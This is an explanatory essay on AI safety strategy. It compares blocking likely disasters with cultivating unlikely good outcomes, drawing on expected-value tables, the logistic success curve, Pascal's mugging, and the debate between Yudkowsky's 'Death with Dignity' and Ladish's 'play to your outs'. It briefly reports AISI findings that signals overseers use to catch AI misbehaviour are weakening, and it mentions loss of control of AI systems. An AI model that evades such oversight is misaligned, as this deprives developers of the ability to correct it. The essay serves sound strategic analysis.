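# Steering AI development toward unlikely good outcomes

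## What does it mean to steer toward an unlikely good outcome?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People might misuse a powerful system, developers might lose control of one, or companies and governments might race to build one before anybody knows how to make it safe. Most strategy in the field focuses on blocking, which means lowering the chance of a specified bad outcome, for example by restricting a dangerous capability. Steering toward an unlikely good outcome means cultivating it, which is raising the chance of a specified good development that would probably not happen by default.

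Computer security has examples of both blocking and cultivating, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or help the owner repair it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, is an example of blocking. It came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking and a few other sensitive subjects and pass them to an older, less capable model, so an attacker who asks for malicious code should get little benefit from Fable 5's extra skill. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and is an example of cultivating. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic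 kept this arrangement for the models' November successors, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

More has to go right for the repairs than for the restriction. Once a classifier stops a request, nothing further is needed, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a patch and got users to install it. Anthropic began the repair programme in April 2026 with an earlier model and about 50 partner organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches, since it was still early in the customary 90-day period before public disclosure, but some maintainers had already asked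 it to slow down.

Repairing software also makes a disastrous cyberattack less likely, so one could reasonably classify the programme as blocking. It counts as cultivating here because it aims directly to get critical software repaired before attackers can exploit it, a good outcome that probably wouldn't happen if everyone carried on as usual.

### Basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. That last condition is the hardest to meet because people cannot easily check the work of a system that outperforms them. Superintelligence, the extreme case, is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

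A person's mainline is the course of events they consider most likely. Somebody who expects ordinary research to solve alignment has a mainline that ends well, while somebody who doesn't may see the same solution as a remote possibility. A long shot is a project that will probably fail but would greatly improve the outcome if it succeeded.

People usually compare a long shot with a safer project by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a flourishing future is worth 100 units and a ruined one 0, a 10% chance of flourishing has an expected value of 10. The units are arbitrary, and how much better a great future is than a merely safe one is a separate question.

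### Existential catastrophe and its opposite

An existential risk is a chance of an existential catastrophe. The obvious definition of such a catastrophe, human extinction, can place it at the wrong moment, as *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) shows with an example. A totalitarian regime takes over the earth and prevents all rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so the takeover is the catastrophe. But if humanity keeps a slight chance of escape, the loss may not be permanent, and it is unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition.

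Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. Their most likely historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the planet's future far more valuable than anyone could have expected.

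An event can be a eucatastrophe under this definition even if the future turns out badly. In the earlier example, humanity had a 10% chance of flourishing. Suppose researchers then discover a reliable way to check whether an AI system is aligned, which raises the chance to 40% and the expected value from 10 to 40. The discovery is a eucatastrophe even though the ruined future is still more likely than not. If a war later destroys everything, the war is an existential catastrophe that reduces expected value by 40, but the discovery still counts as a eucatastrophe because it added 30.

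A eucatastrophe can leave humanity no better off than it once was. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If an overthrow returned humanity to its earlier position, expected value would rise roughly a hundredfold but only recover its old level. More events qualify as eucatastrophes when the starting position is worse.

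Greaves used an abstract model to test whether raising existential hope is just another name for lowering existential risk. In the model, some development S would make the future much better, but the future without S would still be much better than extinction. For illustration, the future could have a value of 100 with S, 10 without S, and 0 if there is extinction.

| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if S never happens |
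| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 98.2 | +1.8 | −88.2 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 2% | 11.8 | +88.2 | −1.8 |

At 50%, the suspicion is right, because getting S would be a eucatastrophe, missing it would be a catastrophe, and any work that makes S more likely promotes the first and helps prevent the second. At 98%, S is close to being the status quo, so it makes sense to describe the work as protecting against its loss. At 2%, the work is better described as trying to gain S, because getting it would multiply expected value more than eightfold, while missing it would leave things much as they are. Cultivating therefore differs from blocking because its definition requires an outcome that "would probably not happen by default".

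Greaves gave another reason why the two differ. People naturally count founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but humanity's never founding one is a non-event. A breakthrough that nobody makes is also a non-event. It has no date, which may be part of why strategists find it easier to list disasters than missed opportunities.

Greaves was more doubtful about the practical side. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested that people who try to prepare the world robustly for whatever comes are already increasing existential hope. Greaves replied that if what comes is more danger, such preparation is indirect risk reduction. She left it somewhat open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that anyone can effectively bring about. Her doubt matters for cultivating, because even a large possible gain doesn't justify effort that doesn't change its chance.

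The definitions also rely on "much more expected value", which is meaningless when expected value is infinite or undefined. Sandberg (2018), in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, pointed out that this can happen if value has no upper limit and very large values are not improbable enough. He suggested comparing whole distributions instead. One prospect is better than another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely to. This method doesn't require an average, but it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked.

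### What "low probability" can mean

People who call a good outcome improbable may be making any of three claims, and the claims call for different responses.

People who call a good outcome unlikely may mean that it is unlikely unless someone makes a special effort. It could still be easy to achieve with that effort. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing the model that Anthropic had given to its repair partners. That was more than ten times the number it had found with an earlier model two releases before. Anyone extrapolating from past releases would have thought that total very improbable, but one project reached it with the right tool. If an outcome is unlikely only because nobody is working on it, its low probability is a reason to start.

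An "unlikely good outcome" may mean one that a particular project is unlikely to bring about, though the outcome itself can still be probable. If 100 teams each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That figure depends heavily on independence. If all the teams share a mistaken assumption, they will fail together, and the hundredth team adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

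People who give a good outcome a 1% chance may also mean that the chance is small and nobody really knows the number. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units and the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%. The expected value then lies between 0.1 and 50 units, a 500-fold range, and the project could be a waste of money or well worth funding. Sandberg borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth between hoping for something with a probability behind it and hoping for something merely possible. He put fixing climate change in the first group, since people have some idea how it might happen, and humanity one day resurrecting the dead in the second, since nobody knows where to begin. Attaching a precise percentage to a merely possible outcome can make it look as if there is a real probability behind it.

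Unreliable estimates also lead people to confuse an improvement in the world with the discovery that it was already better than they thought. Greaves discussed a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. Expectations collapse when the public finds this out, but she would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery is only evidence of it. Similarly, if researchers learned that alignment had been easy all along, their estimate of the future's value would jump, but the discovery would not have caused most of that value. Work counts as cultivating only if it changes the chance of the good development, and a rise in somebody's estimate does not prove that it has.

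Steering toward an unlikely good outcome doesn't require optimism, which Sandberg described as the view that good things are likely to happen. A person can think the most likely future is grim and still work to avoid it.

### Three pathways

Defensive technology reduces the harm another technology can do without changing that technology. For example, a software patch limits what a hacking tool can do. Defensive technology helps most when it arrives before the threat, so its advocates often argue for differential technology development, which means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive.

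Cooperation between rivals is the second pathway. Companies or states that would all prefer a slower, more careful pace may still race, because each expects the others to. The goal is a cooperative equilibrium, in which every rival shows restraint and none gains by being the first to abandon it.

An alignment breakthrough would be a discovery that gives developers good reason to trust systems more capable than themselves. Steadily improving current methods might not produce one, in which case somebody would have to fund ideas, most of which will fail.

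### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

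*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on the same assessment to argue that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The acceleration may not compound, because by her account each improvement takes more work to find than the last. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to speed up again.

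Alignment has not kept up with AI capabilities, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) say it is unsolved. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already warned that capabilities had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

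The time for either strategy may be short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models with comparable hacking skills within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards. The early end of that range fell in December 2026. Once such models are common, one company's restrictions on its own model will prevent much less hacking, and every unpatched flaw will be easier to exploit. The value of a long shot also depends on how much time is left. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results is worth a good deal if superintelligence is twenty years away, but perhaps nothing if Cotra's extrapolation is right.

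## When is an unlikely success worth more than blocking a likely disaster?

A project that is unlikely to succeed can be worth more than one that reliably makes the world slightly safer, but only if it would succeed in the cases where disaster would otherwise happen. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% unless a breakthrough arrives in time to prevent it, and a funder can afford only one of two projects. The blocking project lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The long shot raises the chance of the breakthrough from 2% to 4%. The breakthrough prevents a disaster only if one was otherwise coming, so the long shot lowers the chance of disaster by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8 of a percentage point. Blocking is slightly better here, but small changes to the example can reverse that.

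| Version of the example | Blocking saves (points) | Long shot saves (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster is 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long shot adds 2.5 points to the chance of a breakthrough | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only 10% of the extra breakthroughs come where disaster was on the way | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 80% of the extra breakthroughs come where disaster was on the way | 1.0 | 1.6 |

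Pessimism doesn't automatically favour long shots. The break-even at 50% assumes that the blocking project still removes one percentage point when the danger is greater. If it instead removes a fixed share of the danger (here, one-fortieth), it saves 1.25 points at 50% and is worth more than the long shot at every level of risk.

The circumstances in which the extra breakthroughs happen matter more than either break-even point. An alignment project might be most likely to succeed if alignment is fairly easy, but then ordinary methods would probably have worked too, so most of the project's successes wouldn't change the outcome. A project aimed at the hard case, where ordinary methods fail, could have a lower chance of success and still save more people.

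In the original example, the blocking project has a 99% chance of making no difference to whether disaster happens, and the long shot has a 99.2% chance of making none. People tend to think of blocking as the dependable option, but the long shot's failures are just easier to see. A blocking project can meet all its goals and still turn out to have been unnecessary or insufficient.

### Several long shots at once

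A funder with more money can back several long shots. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 3% chance of producing the breakthrough, and there is no other route to it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the ten projects would all succeed or all fail together, the chance is still 3%.

If the chance of disaster is 40%, ten independent projects with a 3% chance of success each would reduce it by about 10.5 percentage points in total, while ten blocking projects at one point each would reduce it by 10. If the ten unlikely projects all succeed or all fail together, they reduce it by only 1.2 points. Real portfolios are usually somewhere in between. For example, if all ten projects rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 30% chance of success if it is, then each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least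 one success is just under 10%.

Even independent projects get less valuable as the portfolio grows, because a second breakthrough adds nothing once the first has prevented the disaster. The first project saves 1.2 points, the seventh about 1.0 and the tenth 0.9. A funder with these numbers would back about six long shots and spend the rest on blocking, unless the blocking projects also had diminishing returns, which they probably would.

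### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) defended the willingness of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two grants have the same expected value, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally promising. The organisation suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

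Karnofsky's historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. He argued that looking for such hits means giving up sensible-sounding rules, such as requiring strong evidence or deferring to expert opinion, because an idea that already has both good evidence and expert support has probably attracted other funders. He admitted that outsiders would often see the resulting grants as overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk the outsiders would be right.

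A funder that expects most grants to fail, and doesn't require evidence beforehand, may take a long time to notice that its judgement is bad. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study that would count the hits. Karnofsky had conceded that his historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember successes and forget failures, but he thought the pool of comparable philanthropists was fairly small.

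Coefficient Giving reports in *Hits-Based Giving* that in 2017 it began making large grants to David Baker's laboratory, whose plan to use machine learning in protein design had struggled to attract sustained funding. Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The funder's misses include research on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which didn't secure most of the proposed public funding. These examples show that long shots can succeed, but not how often. In the invented comparison, the better project depends on whether a long shot adds 2 points or 3, and a handful of examples is too few to tell which.

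Coefficient Giving has also added a warning that was less prominent in 2016. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and notes that failed bets can do real harm, so a lower-risk project can be the better choice even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. If the invented long shot adds one point to the chance of a breakthrough instead of two, it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 points. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of backfiring, perhaps by revealing a new method of attack, and that backfiring would raise the chance of disaster by 30 points. That adds 0.3 points of risk, leaving a net reduction of 0.1. Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best is therefore important for long shots in AI safety, where a failed project may do more harm than wasting the money.

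Preventing a disaster also differs from ordinary giving in how much one success can achieve. One grant might do thousands of times as much good as another, but the hypothetical breakthrough can save at most the 40 points at stake, or 40 times what the blocking project saves. To break even, the long shot must therefore raise the breakthrough's chance by at least one-fortieth, or 2.5 percentage points. If it adds only 0.1 of a point, blocking is 25 times better.

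### The logistic success curve

How far a given effort moves a probability depends on where the probability starts. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 1% chance has odds of 1/99. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to their logarithm, called the log odds, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to about 67%, and a 1% chance to about 2%.

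| Starting chance | Chance after the odds double | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A small change in natural log odds changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times as much. That multiplier is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Plotting probability against log odds gives an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

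Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, applied the curve to strategy in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber wants to help a startup whose founder shows little sign of taking security seriously, and argues that raising its chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are a million to one, tactful advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to one, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. Coral thinks it makes more sense to look for improvements in a project that starts with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to 47%.

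The shape is plausible when success requires many things to go right. If most of them are missing, fixing one rarely helps, and if nearly all are in place, another fix is usually redundant. One more improvement is most likely to decide the outcome between these extremes. But this is a rule of thumb. A month of work doesn't necessarily multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere, and the first few people on a neglected problem may achieve a lot more than the next few on a crowded one.

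The curve gives some reason to doubt that the two invented projects would cost the same. Reducing the chance of disaster from 40% to 39% improves the odds of avoiding it by about 4%. Raising the chance of a breakthrough from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles its odds, which is about 17 times as large a step in log odds. The claim that a project will do this for the same money needs a reason, and the best one available is probably that nobody has seriously tried yet.

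Suppose a strategist thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that it is a toss-up. A project that doubles the odds of survival only in the nearly hopeless case adds about 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while one that doubles them only in the toss-up adds about 1.7. The strategist should therefore choose the second project while still expecting the nearly hopeless case, although Coral warns that it is tempting to slide from working for the less likely world to believing in it.

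Very large improvements are an important exception. In a grim world with a 0.1% chance of survival, a blocking project that improves the odds by 4% adds about 0.004 percentage points. A breakthrough that multiplied the odds by 10,000 would raise the chance of survival to 91%, so a long shot that made this breakthrough two percentage points more likely would add about 1.8 points, over 400 times as much. The logistic curve therefore counts against modest improvements in a grim world, but it can favour a long shot that would change the situation completely. The weakest part of this argument is the assumed two-point increase, because whatever makes the world so grim, such as careless developers or a very hard technical problem, probably makes the breakthrough harder to achieve as well.

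Log odds are useful for judging how hard an improvement is, but they make a bad goal. A gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance of survival at 1% or 9% gives a 5% chance overall, so it is better than a guaranteed 4% for anyone who wants to survive. But the gamble's average log odds are equivalent to only about a 3% chance, so somebody maximising log odds would choose the guaranteed 4%.

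### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

Coral treats raising the chance of survival from one in a million to one in 200,000 as negligible, but an expected-value calculation can make it look enormous. If survival means a trillion people will live, an extra four chances in a million are worth four million lives. The same reasoning applies to much smaller chances if the possible benefit is proportionally larger.

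Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any guaranteed good, however great the good and however tiny the chance. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen described in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the chance of honesty isn't zero and value has no upper limit, the stranger can keep raising the promise until paying has the higher expected value.

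Refusing to gamble on unlikely successes is harder to justify than it sounds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten for a 0.1% relative reduction in its probability, which seems an excellent deal. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and predictably dies that night.

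Beckstead and Thomas showed that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to be reckless, their word for fanatical, and accept every trade. The second is to be timid, and at some point refuse a very slightly lower probability no matter how much the payoff increases. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They set the third aside and examined the costs of the other two.

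One argument against timidity starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Within that 10%, a modified rescue saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is clearly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, a failure saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. A timid theory can imply that this final version is no better than the original, even though every change was an improvement.

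A timid theory also makes present choices depend on remote events. If value has an upper limit, how much good anyone can still do depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* raises a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt, and concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the results of rejecting it.

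Fanaticism has strange results too. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every possible outcome. A person who had played and won any amount would swap the winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every reckless theory allows a gamble like this or else violates an even more basic principle. Under weak assumptions, reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite guarantee.

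A popular compromise is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). But it is hard to decide what counts as very small, and the thresholds Kosonen mentioned in her interview differ by a factor of up to 200 billion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion.

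Whether a probability falls below a threshold also depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. A serious risk of a catastrophic pandemic this century becomes negligible if one considers each hour separately. One can avoid this by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes of a choice, up to some small total probability. But Beckstead and Thomas pointed out that one would still care enormously whether a chance fell just above or just below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.00001, a bet with a 0.000011 chance of success could be compelling while one with a 0.00001 chance was worth almost nothing, even though taking the first is hardly less objectionable.

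### Why chances of 0.1% to 10% are different

Most of this trouble disappears for a long shot with a 0.1% to 10% chance of success. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, the strictest of the three. A long shot with these odds can also be worthwhile without astronomical stakes. If the hypothetical disaster would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the long shot saves an expected 64 million of them, not counting future generations. When both projects aim to prevent the same disaster, its severity affects both equally, so the choice depends only on which is more likely to prevent it.

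A chance in this range can also fit our ordinary understanding of the world. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compared the mugger with a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children, in return for pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. He stipulated that the two offers have the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits what people already believe about the world, whereas the mugger's interdimensional magic would overturn those beliefs. Kaczmarek argued that people may ignore outcomes that are possible only under theories they scarcely believe, but must take other outcomes seriously. By this test, an unexpectedly good method of checking an AI system's goals resembles the snow, because it would surprise most researchers without contradicting known physics.

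Some of the problem remains, because a plan may need several unlikely steps. Four independent steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of 1 in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. More importantly, a donor's decision depends on how much the donation changes the chance of success, and that change can be tiny even when the chance itself is not. If the invented long shot costs $100 million, a donor who gives $1,000 pays for one part in 100,000 of it and lowers the chance of disaster by about 1 in 12.5 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore.

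People who ignore tiny probabilities would also have to ignore the same donation to the blocking project, since it lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 in 10 million. Discounting tiny probabilities therefore gives no reason to prefer blocking. Kosonen replied to this sort of discounting by imagining an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores their own system's tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth, although together they could probably have stopped it. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same point with a pedestrian, who gains almost nothing from looking both ways at any single crossing but would be foolish to give up the habit.

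Adding up small contributions helps only if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success, so a thousand donors to Pascal's mugger are no better off than one. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, found it hard to reject mainstream projects to protect the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also thought it naive to insist that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

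## Does betting on an unlikely success distort judgement?

The calculations so far took their probabilities as given, but people who badly want a plan to work may misjudge its chances. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that they usually do. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000. He argued that humanity was almost certain to die because nobody would solve alignment in time, and that people should keep trying to improve the odds without pretending they were good. By "dignity" he meant humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubled a minuscule chance of survival still counted as progress.

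The date and the title led some readers to think the whole essay was a joke. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment Yudkowsky endorsed, that the only jokes were the title and the final answer, which pretends the rest is an April Fool's prank. Everything else was sincere, though "0%" was a figure of speech. MIRI hadn't given up, and it didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook.

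### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was responding to an argument for plans that work only if a doubtful assumption is true, such as that more intelligent AI systems will automatically be more moral. (MIRI started from that assumption, and Yudkowsky abandoned it within a few years.) If the assumption is false, the argument goes, everyone dies whatever anybody does, so there seems to be nothing to lose by acting as if it were true.

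His main reply was that people in the surviving worlds had kept working with their most accurate picture of the situation until it turned out to be wrong in some helpful way, and they were ready to take advantage. He called such a surprise a positive model violation. He didn't think these people had guessed a lucky fact and bet everything on it. One preparation he had wanted, in a discussion published some months earlier, was a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He thought taking advantage of almost any welcome surprise would require such a group.

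A specific miracle is also much less likely to happen than at least one miracle of any kind. Suppose 20 possible miracles each have an independent 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one is about 9.5%, or about 19 times the chance of any particular one. To achieve as much on average, a team that prepares for a single miracle must therefore be about 19 times as good at exploiting it as a generalist team is at exploiting whichever one happens.

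That is plausible for surprises that come from outside, such as a sudden change in public opinion. It is less convincing for research, where someone usually has to bet years of work on a specific idea before there is any breakthrough to exploit. If everyone in the field remained a generalist and waited for a breakthrough, there might never be one.

Yudkowsky next argued that people don't stop at one comfortable improbability. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they would be doomed if it were true, so they may as well assume it isn't. Suppose someone makes three such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If the person's plan has a 50% chance of success if all three are true and none otherwise, its overall chance is 1.35%. A dull project with a 2% chance and no special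 assumptions would be better, but someone who has forgotten the assumptions will compare 2% with 50%. Two more assumptions at 30% would reduce the plan's chance to about 0.1%.

All of this is consistent with maximizing expected value, since anyone who calculated it correctly would choose the dull project. Yudkowsky complained that people who bet everything on an improbable assumption don't keep count of how often they do it. He thought that even if the argument for doing so were valid, a person could use it only once.

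He also argued that there was still something to lose. Desperate schemes take money and people away from work on the problem as it really is, and he thought most of them do active harm, because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He thought that lying about how much hope there was in order to raise money would do harm too. If a real opportunity appeared later, people would need to trust each other in order to act on it, and nobody would have a reason to believe those who had lied.

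The essay's treatment of numbers is its weakest part. Yudkowsky claimed that if a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%, because unforeseen problems usually make things worse. When rocket engineers are wrong about something fundamental, the rocket explodes rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. This is a good reason to lower such estimates, but he gave no data to show that 40% should become roughly zero instead of 10%, and a project with a 10% chance of success could be an excellent one.

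### Nine wrong guesses

There is a little evidence about the psychology. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes an exercise with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose players normally learn the rules by moving things around. Raemon, who was testing a workshop on planning, asked people to write a complete solution before making any moves and to give a probability for each step.

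Three junior alignment researchers tried the level separately. Each decided that it was basically impossible unless a questionable guess about the rules was right, then gave that guess a 70% chance. When that guess failed, each made another they wouldn't normally have believed, again at about 70%, and then a third. All nine guesses failed, and only one researcher lowered their estimate, to 60%. If the estimates had been accurate and the guesses independent, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 40,000 tries.

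The researchers were right that some solution existed, because a designer had made sure of it, but they mistakenly gave most of that certainty to the first solution they could think of. Nobody has made sure that alignment is solvable in the time available, so in alignment, needing an assumption to be true in order to succeed is even weaker evidence that it is true.

The exercise was very small and had no control group, and puzzle designers try to mislead players. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, also did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given an appropriately low estimate. A third gave even odds to each of three attempts and was still surprised by how strange the errors were. The habit is real, but some people seem able to avoid it.

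### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted nearly all of this but disliked the slogan. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an out is an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 40 left in her deck. Her chance is 5%, but protecting her position for a longer game is worth nothing, so she should play in whatever way lets her win if she draws one.

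Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. The mindset still matters if despair stops people from looking for good plans. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. He didn't want anyone to choose a clever scheme and assume it would work, and he thought people with no outs (possible ways to succeed) should spend most of their time looking for them.

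He also distinguished between working to meet an unlikely condition for success and assuming that it has been met, which Yudkowsky's essay had left unclear. Any plan that avoids extinction will probably need several things to go right, and it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. For example, survival might require a reliable test of an AI system's goals (20% likely), enough time to use it (30%) and developers who act on the results (50%). If these are independent, the chance of getting all three is 3%. Research that raises the first figure to 40% doubles the total to 6%, and the researcher still takes the other two probabilities into account rather than assuming anything convenient. Somebody who assumes that the test exists, and builds a more powerful system because of it, hasn't made any of the three more likely.

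In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, the engineer Eric Drexler contrasts spectators, who estimate the odds, with participants, who start from success and work backwards to what it requires. In his view, superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters", so people planning for any future that matters can assume powerful AI will help with their other problems. He doesn't consider this optimistic, because he makes no claim about how likely those futures are.

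Drexler's method is a good way to find useful projects. If two problems must both be solved, it makes sense to design a solution to one that relies on the other being solved. But this works only if solving the other problem is necessary. MIRI now wants governments to prevent superintelligence for a long time, and humanity could survive in that future without knowing how to steer it. A planner who ignores that possibility might support work that makes a ban harder to achieve. Working backwards also doesn't account for the damage a project would do if the other problem went unsolved, so someone still has to estimate the odds of that before choosing what to do.

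### Where the card game misleads

*Magic* players know which cards are in their decks. Joe Collman, one of Ladish's readers, objected that people working on AI risk don't know all their outs and never will. They may wrongly think a plan is an out, and while pursuing it they may ruin several others they haven't noticed. For example, a campaign to discredit an AI company might seem like the last chance to slow it down, but it could destroy the trust its safety staff would need to make an agreement with outsiders.

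Desperate people easily overlook one way they could still win, which is that their situation isn't as bad as they think. Another reader pointed out that if this is a serious possibility, sensible ordinary play is usually better than gambling on one special card, because the gamble could throw away a game the player wasn't losing.

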